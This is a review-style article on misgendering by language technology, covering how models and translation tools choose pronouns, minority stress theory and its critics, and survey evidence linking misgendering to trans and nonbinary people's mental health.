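# Misgendering by language technology: psychological harm, minority stress and the ethics of pronoun errors

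## What misgendering is and how software comes to do it

Misgendering is referring to a person with pronouns, titles or other gendered words that do not match the gender they say they are. It can happen to anyone, but it disproportionately affects trans and nonbinary people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth and who may be neither men nor women. Relatives, colleagues, doctors and officials have long done it, by accident or on purpose. Software now does it too, because translation programs, meeting summarisers and chatbots write about people, and English sentences about people usually need *he*, *she* or *they*.

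### The terms

Suppose Maria Lopez, a trans woman, runs the front desk of a clinic. "Ask Maria whether he has the key" misgenders her, and so does "Mr Lopez is at the desk." In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) count wrongly gendered nouns and inflections as misgendering, along with wrong pronouns, because in many languages a word ending alone can mark someone as a man or a woman.

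Deadnaming is calling a trans or nonbinary person by a name they have given up. If Daniel went by Sarah until 2019, saying "Sarah is on leave today" deadnames him and may reveal to a new colleague that he is trans.

Stated pronouns are the ones a person asks others to use, as in "I'm Sam, and I use *they* and *them*." Many people put theirs in an email signature or a profile field. Others can then use the right pronouns for them, but stated pronouns don't fully describe someone's gender. In *MISGENDERED*, an early test of how language programs handle pronouns, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) caution that a person who uses *she* may be nonbinary and a person who uses *xe* may not be.

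English speakers have for centuries used singular *they* for someone unknown ("Somebody left their umbrella") and to avoid revealing a person's gender. In *Beyond She and He*, Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues (2025) review research on gender-neutral pronouns and distinguish these uses from a more recent one, in which *they* refers to a particular, known person who is nonbinary ("Sasha is late; they missed the train").

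Neopronouns are newer third-person pronouns such as *xe* or *ze*, which some people use instead of *he*, *she* or *they*, as in "Aamari forgot xyr coat, so I'll take it to xem." They remain rare in English, but Swedish has adopted one, *hen*, which entered the Swedish Academy's glossary in 2015 and which younger Swedes in particular now use widely.

All these definitions depend on whether the words used for a person match the gender that person states. Some people reject this standard because they think *he* and *she* should follow sex rather than stated gender. In their view, "he" is the correct word for Maria, and many of them also reject the term "misgendering". Both sides can still agree on when the words used don't match the stated gender. They disagree about whether the mismatch is wrong, which depends on what pronouns mean.

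### Where software gets a pronoun

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and most new writing tools, learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Where a sentence needs a pronoun, the model gives each candidate a probability and usually picks a likely one. Often nobody has told the program which pronoun is right. People refer to themselves as *I*, which has no gender in English, so software that turns speech into a report about the speaker must either repeat the name or supply a pronoun that the speaker never said.

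The simplest way for software to guess someone's gender is from their first name. Some tools look the name up in official records or in counts of how many men and women have it. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) reports a 2023 study in which every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. Adding more names would not have helped, because a tool that can only return "male" or "female" cannot correctly classify someone who is neither. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) rejects the practice outright for real people, partly because they cannot contest the guess.

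Language models also associate names with genders, without using a list. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, gave models the lines "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked for the person's likely gender. One answer they print is "male". Their marking scheme is open to question because it treats *xe* as proof that Alex is nonbinary, the inference that Hossain and colleagues warn against. But the only basis for "male" was the name.

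Voice can play the same part when the software works from sound. An Italian translation of "I have become a student" needs *diventato* for a man and *diventata* for a woman, and the English does not show which is right. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied speech-translation models that faced this choice in Spanish, French and Italian. Without the audio, the models strongly favoured the masculine, but vocal cues could override that default. Masking between 1 and 20 per cent of the most influential sound features flipped the gender of the translated word in 37 to 47 per cent of examples. So a trans woman whose voice resembles those of the men in the training recordings runs a real risk of being translated with *diventato*. The benchmark had only masculine and feminine answers, so it does not measure how the models treat nonbinary speakers.

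Job titles can also lead models to assign a gender. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, had people write 640 short texts and in April 2025 asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite them. One rewrite called a social worker a "nice lady", though the original had used no pronoun for that person. The rewrites used *he* for doctors and *she* for nurses, and tended to use *he* for jobs with no gender stereotype. Another text used only *they* for a Mrs Thompson, and the rewrite changed it to *she*. That case is harder to judge because many readers would think "Mrs" justifies *she*, but the same rewrite kept *they* in a quotation about her.

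Much of this misgendering goes back to the training text. Hossain and colleagues counted pronouns in C4, a large collection of web text used to train one family of models, and found 220 times as many masculine pronouns as forms of *xe*. A word that rare is seldom the most likely next word, even just after someone has asked for it. According to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), models tend to replace neopronouns with *he* or *she*, mostly changing *xe* and *ze* to *she* and often changing *ae*, *co* and *thon* to *he*.

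Translation adds another pronoun problem, because Turkish *o*, Finnish *hän* and Indonesian *dia* all cover both "he" and "she". For *Translate With Care*, Zahraei and Emami (2025) built 3,950 test cases in six such languages. One Finnish example describes a king and a queen and then says that *hän* is helpful and kind, without indicating which of them it means. Every system they tested favoured masculine pronouns where a stereotype could influence the choice. In sentences about leadership and professional success, Google Translate and GPT-4 chose male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. The researchers' solution was to translate the pronoun as "one", which is neutral but rather stiff. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) reports a similar bias in systems that translate from Basque, another genderless language, though this is partly because Spanish and French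 use the masculine as the default form.

In the remaining and least intuitive route, software is given the right pronoun but fails to keep using it. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced a person with a pronoun and tested whether models went on using it. Adding a single sentence about somebody else with a different pronoun cut accuracy by 34 percentage points on average, on a task that people get almost entirely right. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, examined the inner workings of models to find out why. In their central example, a technician "thought that they had been having a bad day", a customer is then referred to as *she*, and the model must fill in the missing pronoun in a sentence about the technician. The text used *they* for the technician, but *she* is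 the most recent pronoun and *he* is the stereotype for technicians.

The team copied parts of a model's internal state from one sentence into its processing of another and checked whether the pronoun changed. All three influences were active at once, and a weighted mixture of them predicted between 91 and 99.5 per cent of the models' choices. The stated pronoun was therefore usually still present in the model's internal state, but the other two influences had outweighed it. The tests used templated sentences and openly available models, so the exact weights may not carry over to the newest commercial systems.

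### A meeting summary about Alex

At the start of a hypothetical weekly meeting at an engineering firm, Alex, who leads the testing team, says, "Just so you know, I use *they*." Marcus explains why a supplier is late, and Alex offers to write to the client. An hour later, everyone on the invitation list receives a summary with the line "Alex said he would write to the client by Friday."

That *he* may have got in before the model wrote anything. Alex may also have filled in the pronoun field of their profile, but that helps only if the summariser receives it. Whether it does can be unclear. Staff at Zoom, the video-meeting company, described three different designs in two years. After a customer complained on the company's user forum (sandrineg, 2023, *Pronouns in Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summary*), an employee announced that summaries would use the pronouns in a person's profile and otherwise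 *they*. Six months later, when another user reported the same problem (ivy1, 2024, *AI companion misgendering attendees*), a Zoom community manager said that summaries used profile pronouns, or else whatever the language model produced. The second rule also appears in a university help page, The New School's *How to Use Meeting Summary with AI Companion*. In December 2025, another employee told a user who had saved *she* and kept getting *he* that the product did not automatically apply saved pronouns at all (CharlieW, 2025, *Pronouns still incorrect*). Forum threads cannot establish how often summaries get pronouns wrong, since people with a correct summary have no reason to post.

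The transcript can also lead software to misgender someone. Speech recognition can drop a short aside like Alex's, and it can garble names. Reckstarr (2025), in *AI Companion has the wrong gender for someone in the meeting*, described a summary that had apparently added "-le" to the end of a man's name and called him *she*. Or Marcus may have called Alex "he" halfway through the conversation, and the summary repeats his mistake.

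Even if the transcript is accurate, the model is still pulled towards *he* when it writes about Alex. The name leans male, at least in the list that Tang and colleagues used, Alex leads a team of engineers, and Marcus, who uses *he*, spoke just before. If the meeting had been in Finnish, with an English summary for head office, the model would have had to choose an English pronoun for every *hän*, which doesn't mark gender. And if a manager asks for a livelier version of the notes, the rewrite could also change *they* to *he*.

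Software can also misread singular *they* without replacing it with *he*. Kotek and colleagues found that a model took *they* in "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine" to mean a whole family. A summary might likewise report that Alex's team will write to the client when Alex had offered to do it.

Readers cannot tell from the finished sentence which of these happened, and each needs a different fix. Passing the profile field to the model does not correct a mistake that Marcus made aloud.

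### Three kinds of error

If Alex had said nothing and the summary still said *he*, the error would be a wrong guess. Sitaram and colleagues call such guesses "gender assumptions", and Kotek and colleagues call them "gendering". Both teams count right guesses as well as wrong ones, so when human judges found assumptions in 70 per cent of GPT-4o's meeting summaries, on average across languages, that was not a misgendering rate. Software can avoid guessing by writing *they* for everyone whose pronouns are unknown, or by repeating the name, but both have drawbacks. Four customers in sandrineg's thread objected to *they* as the default and wanted *he* or *she* instead, and two of them suggested guessing from names. One complained that *they* could mean one person or several, and the other three complained that correcting the pronouns by hand was a nuisance. Some languages also have no neutral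 pronoun that most speakers accept.

In the example, though, Alex had stated a pronoun and the summary overrode it, so the error can't be excused by missing information. Sitaram and colleagues count this separately, as a "gender mistake", and their judges found it in 26 per cent of the same summaries. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) describes a model that was given Elizabeth's pronouns as *he* and *him* and went on to write that Elizabeth is a girl. Neutral wording can also override a stated pronoun, as when someone has said "I use *she*" and the summary uses *they*. Kotek and colleagues note that people may experience this as misgendering.

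Software can also misgender people because a user asks it to. A user might tell a chatbot to use *he* for someone who doesn't use that pronoun, or to write about a person under their old name. A program that complies is following an instruction rather than making an error of information. The user may be malicious, may sincerely believe that pronouns follow sex, or may be a novelist writing a hostile character. Most of the responsibility moves to the user, though the developer still decides whether the software complies. Mount Holyoke College's *Zoom AI Companion and FAQs* makes a similar distinction. It tells people whose pronouns come out wrong that saying them aloud in the meeting may help, without guaranteeing it. If use of the tool leads a person to misgender someone purposefully and repeatedly, it refers readers to the office that handles complaints under Title IX, the American law against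 sex discrimination in education.

How much these errors matter depends first on whether misgendering harms people. Psychologists who think it does mostly explain the harm through minority stress, the extra, lasting stress that comes from belonging to a stigmatised group. Evidence that people cause harm by misgendering others would not by itself prove that software does. Misgendering by a program may hurt less because a program has no contempt to express, but a summary goes to everyone on the distribution list and looks like the official record. It also matters how often software misgenders people, which a few striking examples cannot show. Even solid evidence of harm would not settle who has a duty to prevent it or how far a developer must go, and someone who bases that duty on respect may think it holds even where nobody can measure any harm.

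## Minority stress theory and where pronouns fit in it

On average, trans and nonbinary people have poorer mental health than cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. *Mental health outcomes in transgender and non-binary people* (Hainey, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 earlier reviews that drew on 754 studies. In the pooled figures, half of trans and nonbinary people had thought about suicide at some point in their lives, 29 per cent had attempted it and 47 per cent had injured themselves without intending to die. The odds of each were about three and a half times those for cisgender people. If 10 in 100 cisgender people had thought about suicide, odds 3.5 times as high would mean that about 28 in 100 trans and nonbinary people had, which is 2.8 times the risk.

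The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. Of 20 studies that compared rates of depression, 15 found higher rates among trans and nonbinary people and five found no difference. But estimates of eating disorders ranged from 17.7 per cent in studies that used questionnaires to under 1.4 per cent in one study of American health records. Many researchers recruited through gender clinics or asked volunteers to pass the invitation on, and none of the reviews gave separate figures for nonbinary people. Hainey and colleagues note that minority stress theory predicts the gap. Other explanations also predict it, so the gap alone cannot show which is correct.

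### How the theory developed

Psychiatrists once took high rates of depression in a minority as a sign that the minority itself was disordered. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973 and added "transsexualism" to its manual in 1980. Meyer (2003) argued in *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations* that this confused how common depression is in a group with whether belonging to the group should be classified as an illness. A group could have a high rate of depression because others treat it with contempt, even if belonging to it is not an illness.

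Virginia Brooks, who studied lesbian women, proposed in 1981 that their extra stress came from the inferior status society assigned them. Ilan Meyer took up the idea in 1995 with a different emphasis. As Fingerhut, Peplau and Gable (2010) point out, he located the stress in "the juxtaposition of minority and dominant values" and the conflict that follows. The difference matters for pronouns because a colleague who sincerely believes that *he* and *she* follow sex may not regard a trans woman as inferior, but on Meyer's 1995 account, working beside that colleague could still be stressful for her.

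Meyer's 2003 paper gave the theory the form that most researchers now use. It assumes that minority stress adds to the stresses everybody has, such as losing a job, that it is chronic because the attitudes behind it change slowly, and that it comes from society rather than from the person's biology or bad luck. Meyer arranged the stressors from distal to proximal. Distal stressors are events that others cause, such as assault or dismissal. Proximal stressors are the inner responses: expecting rejection and staying on guard for it, hiding who one is, and coming to share society's low opinion of people like oneself. He also included the protection that minority communities give their members, who are not outsiders there and can compare themselves with one another.

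Minority stress theory originally concerned gay, lesbian and bisexual people. *A conceptual framework for clinical work with transgender and gender nonconforming clients* (Hendricks and Testa, 2012) adapted it to trans people, and *Development of the Gender Minority Stress and Resilience Measure* (Testa, Balsam, Bockting and colleagues, 2015) turned the adapted version into a questionnaire. Some distal stressors, such as violence and rejection by relatives, carried over easily, while trouble with identity documents and public toilets was among the new ones. The most important addition was non-affirmation, which happens when others don't recognise a person as the gender they are. The standard examples are using the wrong name or the wrong pronouns for someone.

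Non-affirmation has no close counterpart in the lives of gay people. An English speaker can talk about a colleague for an hour without mentioning the colleague's sexual orientation, but it is hard to say even two sentences about someone without using a pronoun.

### From a wrong pronoun to distress

Suppose Maria Lopez works at a clinic and hears a visitor tell a doctor, "He told me to wait here." In minority stress theory this is a distal stressor, though it fits the category awkwardly. Meyer called distal stressors objective because they do not depend on how the target sees herself. For example, a woman whom others take for a lesbian may be attacked whether or not she considers herself one. Anyone in the room could have heard the visitor say *he*, but the word counts as non-affirmation only because Maria sees herself as a woman.

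The effect on her depends on how she interprets the word. She may take it as a slip or as a judgment of how she looks. Stress researchers call this appraisal, and Meyer used it to explain how an outside event becomes an inner one. The same word from the same visitor can therefore be a trivial stressor for one person and a serious one for another.

If people often misgender Maria, she will start to expect it. She may listen for the pronoun whenever somebody mentions her, or rehearse a correction before a meeting. Meyer regarded this vigilance as stressful in itself, because a person has to keep it up around anyone who might be hostile. He cited a 1985 study of gay men in several countries, in which anticipated rejection predicted distress better than actual rejection did. If the same holds for pronouns, Maria experiences some of the stress even on days when everyone gets hers right.

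She may also begin to hide that she is trans. Scandurra, Bochicchio and colleagues (2020), in *The Italian Validation of the Gender Minority Stress and Resilience Measure*, point out that concealment is harder for many trans people than for gay people, because their bodies may reveal that they are trans. Those who can conceal it often do so by changing how they speak or leaving out parts of their past, and a single *he* can expose a trans woman who has done both. For a nonbinary person, hiding may mean never mentioning that they use *they*, which avoids an argument but guarantees that people will use the wrong pronouns more often.

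The last inner stressor is internalised stigma, which here means shame at being trans. A trans woman who often hears that she is not a woman may come to half believe it. According to the theory, such stress leads to symptoms, mainly of depression and anxiety. Psychologists have added some ordinary mental processes that link the stress to the symptoms, such as brooding over what happened and losing hope that it will change.

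The order of these steps is the weakest part of the theory. In *Factors that drive mental health disparities and promote well-being*, Tebbe and Budge (2022) count misgendering among the external stressors and call the evidence for the sequence mixed. More often, internal stressors occur alongside external ones or explain only part of their effect. The theory also concerns accumulated stress. It does not imply that one stranger's mistake makes anybody ill, and whether a given person is harmed should depend on what else they face and who supports them.

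### Two mechanisms that do not need stigma

Self-verification theory, which the social psychologist William Swann developed from the 1980s, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that view is unflattering. This makes the social world predictable, whereas being seen wrongly unsettles a person's sense of who they are. In some of Swann's experiments, people with a low opinion of themselves preferred a partner who shared it. Meyer drew on a related idea from the sociologist Peter Burke, who held that feedback causes distress when it clashes with a person's identity. Burke called such feedback an identity interruption.

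On this account, the visitor's *he* can bother Maria even if nobody despises her. It should also bother a cisgender man when callers keep addressing him as "madam". How much it bothers either of them should depend on how central gender is to their idea of themselves, so it will bother some cisgender people but not every trans person. This matters for software in particular because a program that writes *he* can contradict a person's self-understanding without having any opinion of them.

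The other mechanism comes from self-determination theory. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci hold that everyone needs autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being able to do what one sets out to do) and relatedness (closeness to others). Misgendering could obstruct all three. When Maria is misgendered, somebody else decides how she is described, her efforts to be seen as a woman fail, and the people around her seem not to know her. *Basic Psychological Needs, Authenticity, and Well-being in Transgender and Nonbinary Adults* (2025) reports that trans and nonbinary adults whose needs were better satisfied had greater well-being, partly because they felt able to live authentically.

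Lloyd, Frasca and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Gender Identity Nonaffirmation*, applied the idea directly to non-affirmation, surveying 454 trans people in England twice, a year apart. Of the three needs, competence mattered most, which fits the everyday work of correcting people and not being listened to, though one might have expected relatedness to matter more. The effects through the needs were small, at about a twentieth of a standard deviation or less. The researchers also allow that distress may in turn make the needs harder to meet.

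### The two questionnaires

Much of the later evidence depends on how researchers measure misgendering. Testa and colleagues tested the Gender Minority Stress and Resilience measure on 844 people. It has 58 items in nine scales. Four cover distal stressors (discrimination, rejection, victimisation and non-affirmation), three cover proximal ones (internalised transphobia, negative expectations and non-disclosure) and two cover sources of strength (pride and community connection).

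Sinnard (2021) reprints all six items of the non-affirmation scale in *Development and Validation of the Objectified Body Consciousness Scales*. Respondents rate their agreement with each item from 0 to 4, so total scores range from 0 to 24. Only one item mentions pronouns, and it describes repeatedly having to explain one's gender or correct the pronouns others use. The other five concern being perceived as one's gender, working hard to be seen accurately, and being disrespected because of one's body or appearance.

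A high score therefore does not mean that someone often hears the wrong pronoun. A trans man whom everybody calls *he* could still agree that people don't understand him because they don't see his gender as he does. A nonbinary person who hears *she* all day might disagree with the pronoun item because they never dare to correct anyone. The response format also makes frequency hard to infer. For discrimination, rejection and victimisation, respondents report whether an event has ever happened to them and in which period of life, but for non-affirmation, as for shame and negative expectations, they rate how much they agree. Someone misgendered monthly and someone misgendered hourly can both "strongly agree", and a low mood could push either answer up.

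In Scandurra and colleagues' sample of 203 Italians, people who agreed with one of the scale's six items tended to agree with the rest. The items had an internal consistency of .92 out of a possible 1, compared with .51 for discrimination. Because Italian adjectives are gendered, a literal translation would have misgendered some respondents, so the team replaced the final vowel with an asterisk.

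The Gender Identity Microaggressions Scale, which the psychologist Kevin Nadal published in 2019, has a separate category for misuse of pronouns. A microaggression is a brief, everyday slight, intended or not, that demeans a member of a stigmatised group. The scale's other four categories are denial of gender identity, invasion of bodily privacy (such as a stranger's questions about surgery), behavioural discomfort (such as visible unease around a trans person) and denial of societal transphobia (such as insisting that trans people exaggerate the prejudice against them). Researchers can analyse the pronoun answers on their own, but a study that reports only the total score combines misgendering with the other four categories.

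Neither questionnaire concerns software, and respondents are thinking mostly of other people.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Suppose a survey finds that the people with the highest non-affirmation scores are also the most depressed. Minority stress theory predicts this, but so do other explanations. Depression might come first and lead people to notice and remember more slights, or some third factor might influence both. Thomas, Tener and colleagues (2021), in *Polygenic scores clarify the relationship between mental health and gender diversity*, suggest that genes may affect both gender diversity and mental health, and acknowledge that genes and stressful surroundings may act together. Distress about one's own body could also be a third factor. It could lower a person's mood whatever others call them, and the people who feel it most may also be the ones strangers misgender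 most often.

The theory and these rival explanations make different predictions when the words change but the person stays the same. If misgendering causes distress, the same person should feel worse after it than at other times. Genes and stable temperament cannot explain that difference because they do not change from day to day, but a bad mood could, if it makes people quicker to notice a wrong pronoun. The clearest test is an experiment that assigns right or wrong pronouns at random, so that genes, body and earlier mood do not affect which pronouns a person receives. Only an account in which the words themselves matter predicts a difference in distress between the two conditions.

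An effect of that kind would not support minority stress theory in particular, because self-verification theory also predicts it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to misgender cisgender people in the same way. Self-verification theory implies that cisgender people would mind too. Minority stress theory adds that trans people should mind more, and for longer, because being misgendered reminds them of earlier rejection and leads them to expect more.

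### Bailey's criticism and the replies

J. Michael Bailey, a psychologist at Northwestern University, has argued since 2020 that researchers have assumed the theory's central causal claim instead of testing it. Most of the evidence consists of people's own reports of mistreatment and distress. Both may reflect neuroticism, a lasting and partly genetic tendency towards negative emotion that often appears in early childhood. An anxious person may also read hostility into a neutral remark.

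Ujma, Haltigan and Bailey (2026) tested this with twins and other siblings in *How much is sexual minority stress confounded with familial causes?* If stigma makes gay people unhappy, their heterosexual siblings should be no unhappier than anyone else, but if the cause is genes or upbringing, the siblings should share the unhappiness. Across 17 studies, the mental health gap between heterosexual and non-heterosexual people was 0.41 standard deviations, and it was 47.5 per cent smaller between siblings. The researchers estimate that it was 65.7 per cent smaller between identical twins of different orientation, although the coefficients they print for that comparison imply about 56 per cent.

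Two other facts are awkward for minority stress theory. Black Americans report a great deal of discrimination but do not have higher rates of depression and anxiety than white Americans. The mental health of sexual minorities has also not clearly improved as acceptance has grown, and some studies find that it has worsened.

These objections are serious, but they do not refute the theory. Ujma and colleagues left the largest sibling analysis, bigger than all the others combined, out of their main result because it defined orientation by marriage and reported its findings in a different measure. Including it lowers the reduction between siblings to 27.8 per cent. Such studies also count a twin who hides being gay as heterosexual, which would make the difference within the pair look smaller than it is. The three researchers treat any reduction as a partial refutation, but Meyer's model never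 made stigma the only cause. He wrote that personal predispositions and biological background were integral to the model. As for Black Americans, Meyer had already argued that group solidarity protects people against stigma. Black children usually grow up among relatives who share their position and can teach them how to deal with it, while most gay and trans children do not.

Although not all of Bailey's case survives, stigma probably explains less of the gap than many of the theory's supporters have supposed, at least for sexual orientation. The twin figures can't simply be applied to trans people, whom the 17 studies did not set out to examine, but there is a reason to expect something similar. Hainey and colleagues put the prevalence of autism in trans and nonbinary samples at about 11 per cent, well above the general rate. Misgendering does not cause autism, and autistic people have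 more anxiety and depression than others for reasons that may have nothing to do with pronouns.

The twin studies address why one group is unhappier than another on average, which is a separate question from whether a wrong pronoun hurts the person it refers to. Misgendering could cause real distress and still account for only a small part of the gap between groups, much as insults hurt people in groups whose average mental health is good. An ethical argument about pronouns needs to show only that a wrong pronoun hurts the person.

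Two further proposals try to explain what the theory leaves out. *Supporting sexual minority adolescents* (2026) describes a criticism by Lisa Diamond and Jenna Alley, who think the harm comes more from a lack of social safety than from hostile events. If they are right, a correct pronoun may help by signalling safety as well as by avoiding an insult. The other proposal, which Ujma and colleagues take from a recent review, is that dwelling on stories of victimhood may itself make people unwell. Applied to pronouns, this would mean that people suffer more from misgendering when those around them describe it as grave harm.

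### Are microaggressions a sound thing to measure?

In 2017 the clinical psychologist Scott Lilienfeld criticised research on microaggressions in general, most of which concerned race. He found very little support for five assumptions behind it: that the concept is clear enough to study, that most members of minorities take such remarks badly, that the remarks reveal hidden prejudice and aggression, that researchers can measure them from recipients' reports alone, and that they damage mental health. He recommended that organisations suspend training programmes based on the concept until there was better evidence.

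Monnica Williams, a clinical psychologist who studies racism, argued in a 2020 reply that the concept can be defined. She pointed to research in which white students who were more likely to make such remarks also scored higher on measures of racial prejudice. She also cited studies in which the link with poor mental health remained after researchers adjusted for a general tendency to negative emotion. Such adjustments help, but how much they help depends on how well that tendency is measured.

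Some of Lilienfeld's objections do not apply to misgendering. His hardest cases were ambiguous remarks, such as telling an Asian American student that she speaks good English, where listeners can reasonably disagree about whether there was a slight. It is usually clear whether someone used *he* for a person who uses *she*. Researchers also do not have to prove hidden prejudice, since a slip of the tongue is misgendering too. His last two objections still apply in full. Most studies count wrong pronouns by asking people to remember them, and people who are already depressed may remember more of them or mind them more.

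## Surveys linking misgendering to mental health

Most of the evidence on misgendering and mental health comes from surveys that each participant answers once. Researchers ask trans and nonbinary people how often others misgender them and how they have been feeling. Those who report more misgendering usually also report more distress, but the link is often modest and tends to shrink when researchers compare people who are alike in other respects.

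### How often it happens and how much people mind

Participants in Trans PULSE Canada, a 2019 national survey of trans and nonbinary people aged 14 and over, reported how often others misgendered them with the wrong names, pronouns or gendered language. In *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 1,091 nonbinary participants. Of these, 59 per cent said they were misgendered daily, 30 per cent weekly or monthly, and 11 per cent yearly or less. Among the trans men and women surveyed, 25 per cent said daily.

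This is probably because strangers choose between *he* and *she*, so they seldom guess a nonbinary person's pronouns correctly. Three quarters of those who had asked others to use only *they* reported daily misgendering, compared with 14 per cent of those who had asked for only *he*. About 40 per cent of the nonbinary people who had received all the medical treatment they wanted still reported daily misgendering.

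Asked how they usually felt about being misgendered, 58 per cent of respondents said very or quite upset, 25 per cent neutral, and 17 per cent not that upset or not upset at all. Only 13 per cent corrected people most or all of the time, so a colleague or software company that hears few complaints can't conclude that few people mind.

In these answers, respondents say what upset them, whereas readers have to infer the connection from the statistics below. But being briefly upset is different from having an anxiety disorder, and people can be wrong about the causes of their moods.

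British figures suggest that almost all trans adults are misgendered at some point. Wright, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The association between microaggressions and mental health among UK trans people*, recruited 787 trans adults online and analysed the 574 who had answered all the necessary questions. Of these, 94.8 per cent had experienced misuse of their pronouns at least once in their lives, which includes people who heard one wrong pronoun years ago.

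### Links with lasting symptoms

The social psychologist Kevin McLemore published two early online studies of misgendering in 2015, with 115 and 134 trans participants. In the first, people who reported more misgendering had more negative feelings, felt less authentic and more stigmatised as trans people, felt worse about their appearance, and had a weaker, less coherent sense of identity. But their identity also mattered more to them, and their social self-esteem (roughly, how little they worried about the impression they made on others) was higher. The second study found largely the same results.

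Harm from misgendering doesn't easily explain the self-esteem finding. Perhaps confident people meet more strangers and tell more of them their pronouns, so they have more chances to be misgendered. The finding could also be a fluke, since McLemore compared misgendering with eight outcomes in a small sample. With 115 people, a true correlation between about 0.12 and 0.46 could easily show up as 0.3.

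In a 2018 study, McLemore found that more frequent misgendering was associated with more depression and stress but not more anxiety. Most of the participants were trans men and women. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, McLemore did not control for confounders, which are factors that affect both misgendering and mental health and so can create or distort a link between them. Age is a plausible confounder because younger people report more misgendering and may also be more distressed for other reasons, such as school or money.

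Jacobsen and colleagues did adjust for confounders, and found nearly the reverse pattern. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 20 (mean 10.69, standard deviation 3.74), people misgendered weekly or monthly scored 0.80 points lower than people misgendered daily. After adjustment for age, income, disability, medical treatment and several other characteristics, the difference was 0.555 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 1.06). This is about 0.15 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one person.

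On a depression scale from 0 to 30, the adjusted difference between the same two groups was 0.015 points, which is effectively zero. There was also no clear link with psychological well-being.

People misgendered yearly or less did better than those misgendered daily on all three measures before adjustment, but none of the differences was statistically significant afterwards. The adjusted gap in anxiety was larger for this group, at 0.725 points. However, the group had only 118 people, and the interval ran from 1.58 points lower to 0.13 higher, so the survey leaves it unclear whether people misgendered very rarely fare better than those misgendered daily.

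Jacobsen and colleagues found the weak results surprising, given how many participants had said that misgendering upset them. They suggest that the distress may be intense and then fade. They also note that the average depression score was 15.2, above the usual threshold for concern of 10, so there may have been little variation left for misgendering to explain. Timing may also have mattered, because the question about misgendering covered life in general, while the symptom questions covered the past week or two.

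Another possible reason is that the team adjusted for social support and for a sense of belonging among other nonbinary people. If misgendering drives people away from their friends, losing those friends is part of the harm, and adjusting for social support removes some of that harm from the estimate. If instead well-supported people simply have friends who use the right pronouns, the adjustment is correct. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities using a survey taken at one moment.

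*Associations between misgendering, invalidation, pride, community connectedness, and trauma among nonbinary adults* reports that, among 610 people in the United States and Canada, those who experienced more misgendering had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Neither pride nor closeness to other trans people weakened the link. *Gender Minority Stress and Depressive Symptoms in Transitioned Swiss Transpersons* reports that non-affirmation was one of three factors that helped to explain depressive symptoms among 143 people with an average age of 45. Non-affirmation covers more than wrong pronouns.

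### Pronoun respect and suicide attempts

The most widely quoted figures come from the Trevor Project, an American charity that works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people. Its 2024 survey asked 12,174 trans and nonbinary people aged 13 to 24 how many people in their lives respected their pronouns. The possible answers were none, a few, some, a lot, and most or all. The charity's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (2025) counts the 46 per cent who answered "a lot" or "most or all" as having their pronouns respected. Of these, 11 per cent had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

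The brief also gives this difference as an odds ratio, which is easy to misread. Odds are the number of people something happened to divided by the number it did not happen to. Among 100 young people whose pronouns others respected, 11 had attempted suicide and 89 had not, so the odds were 11 ÷ 89, or 0.124. Among 100 of the other young people, the odds were 17 ÷ 83, or 0.205. Dividing 0.124 by 0.205 gives an odds ratio of 0.60, so the odds of having attempted suicide were about 40 per cent lower among those whose pronouns others respected.

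The odds ratio in the brief is 0.69, meaning 31 per cent lower odds, with a confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.78. It differs from the earlier figure because the Trevor Project adjusted it for age, sexual orientation, gender identity and race or ethnicity. The adjusted analysis in effect compares a white 15-year-old trans boy whose pronouns others respect with another whose pronouns they do not.

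With a baseline of 17 per cent, or odds of 0.205, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 gives odds of 0.141, a probability of about 12.4 per cent. Young people whose pronouns others respected were therefore a little over a quarter less likely to attempt suicide. The Advocate, an American LGBTQ magazine, incorrectly reported that they were 31 per cent less likely. In absolute terms, the difference is between four and five fewer young people in every 100, which would still be a large effect if respect for pronouns caused all of it.

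The Advocate also reports that 23 per cent of young people who said nobody used their pronouns had attempted suicide, compared with 10 per cent of those who said almost everybody did. The rate fell at each level in between. This pattern would be expected if respecting pronouns lowered the risk of suicide attempts, but a confounder that rises in step with pronoun respect could also produce it.

A young person who has told nobody their pronouns will probably answer "none" to this question, though the people around them have had no chance to respect or disrespect those pronouns. It is also not obvious what respecting pronouns would involve for the 17 per cent of the sample who used any or all pronouns.

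### What the adjustment leaves out

Researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they have measured it, as they have with age. In the 2024 survey, 40 per cent of those aged 13 to 17 had their pronouns respected, against 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The Trevor Project's *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026) reports that 15 per cent of LGBTQ+ people in the younger group had attempted suicide in the past year, against 8 per cent in the older group. Young people whose pronouns are not respected are therefore younger, on average, than those whose pronouns are, and would have more suicide attempts even if pronouns made no difference.

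If the two age groups were the same size and only age affected the risk, the rate would be roughly 11.1 per cent where others respect a person's pronouns and 11.9 per cent where they do not. Age alone can therefore explain less than one percentage point of the six-point gap.

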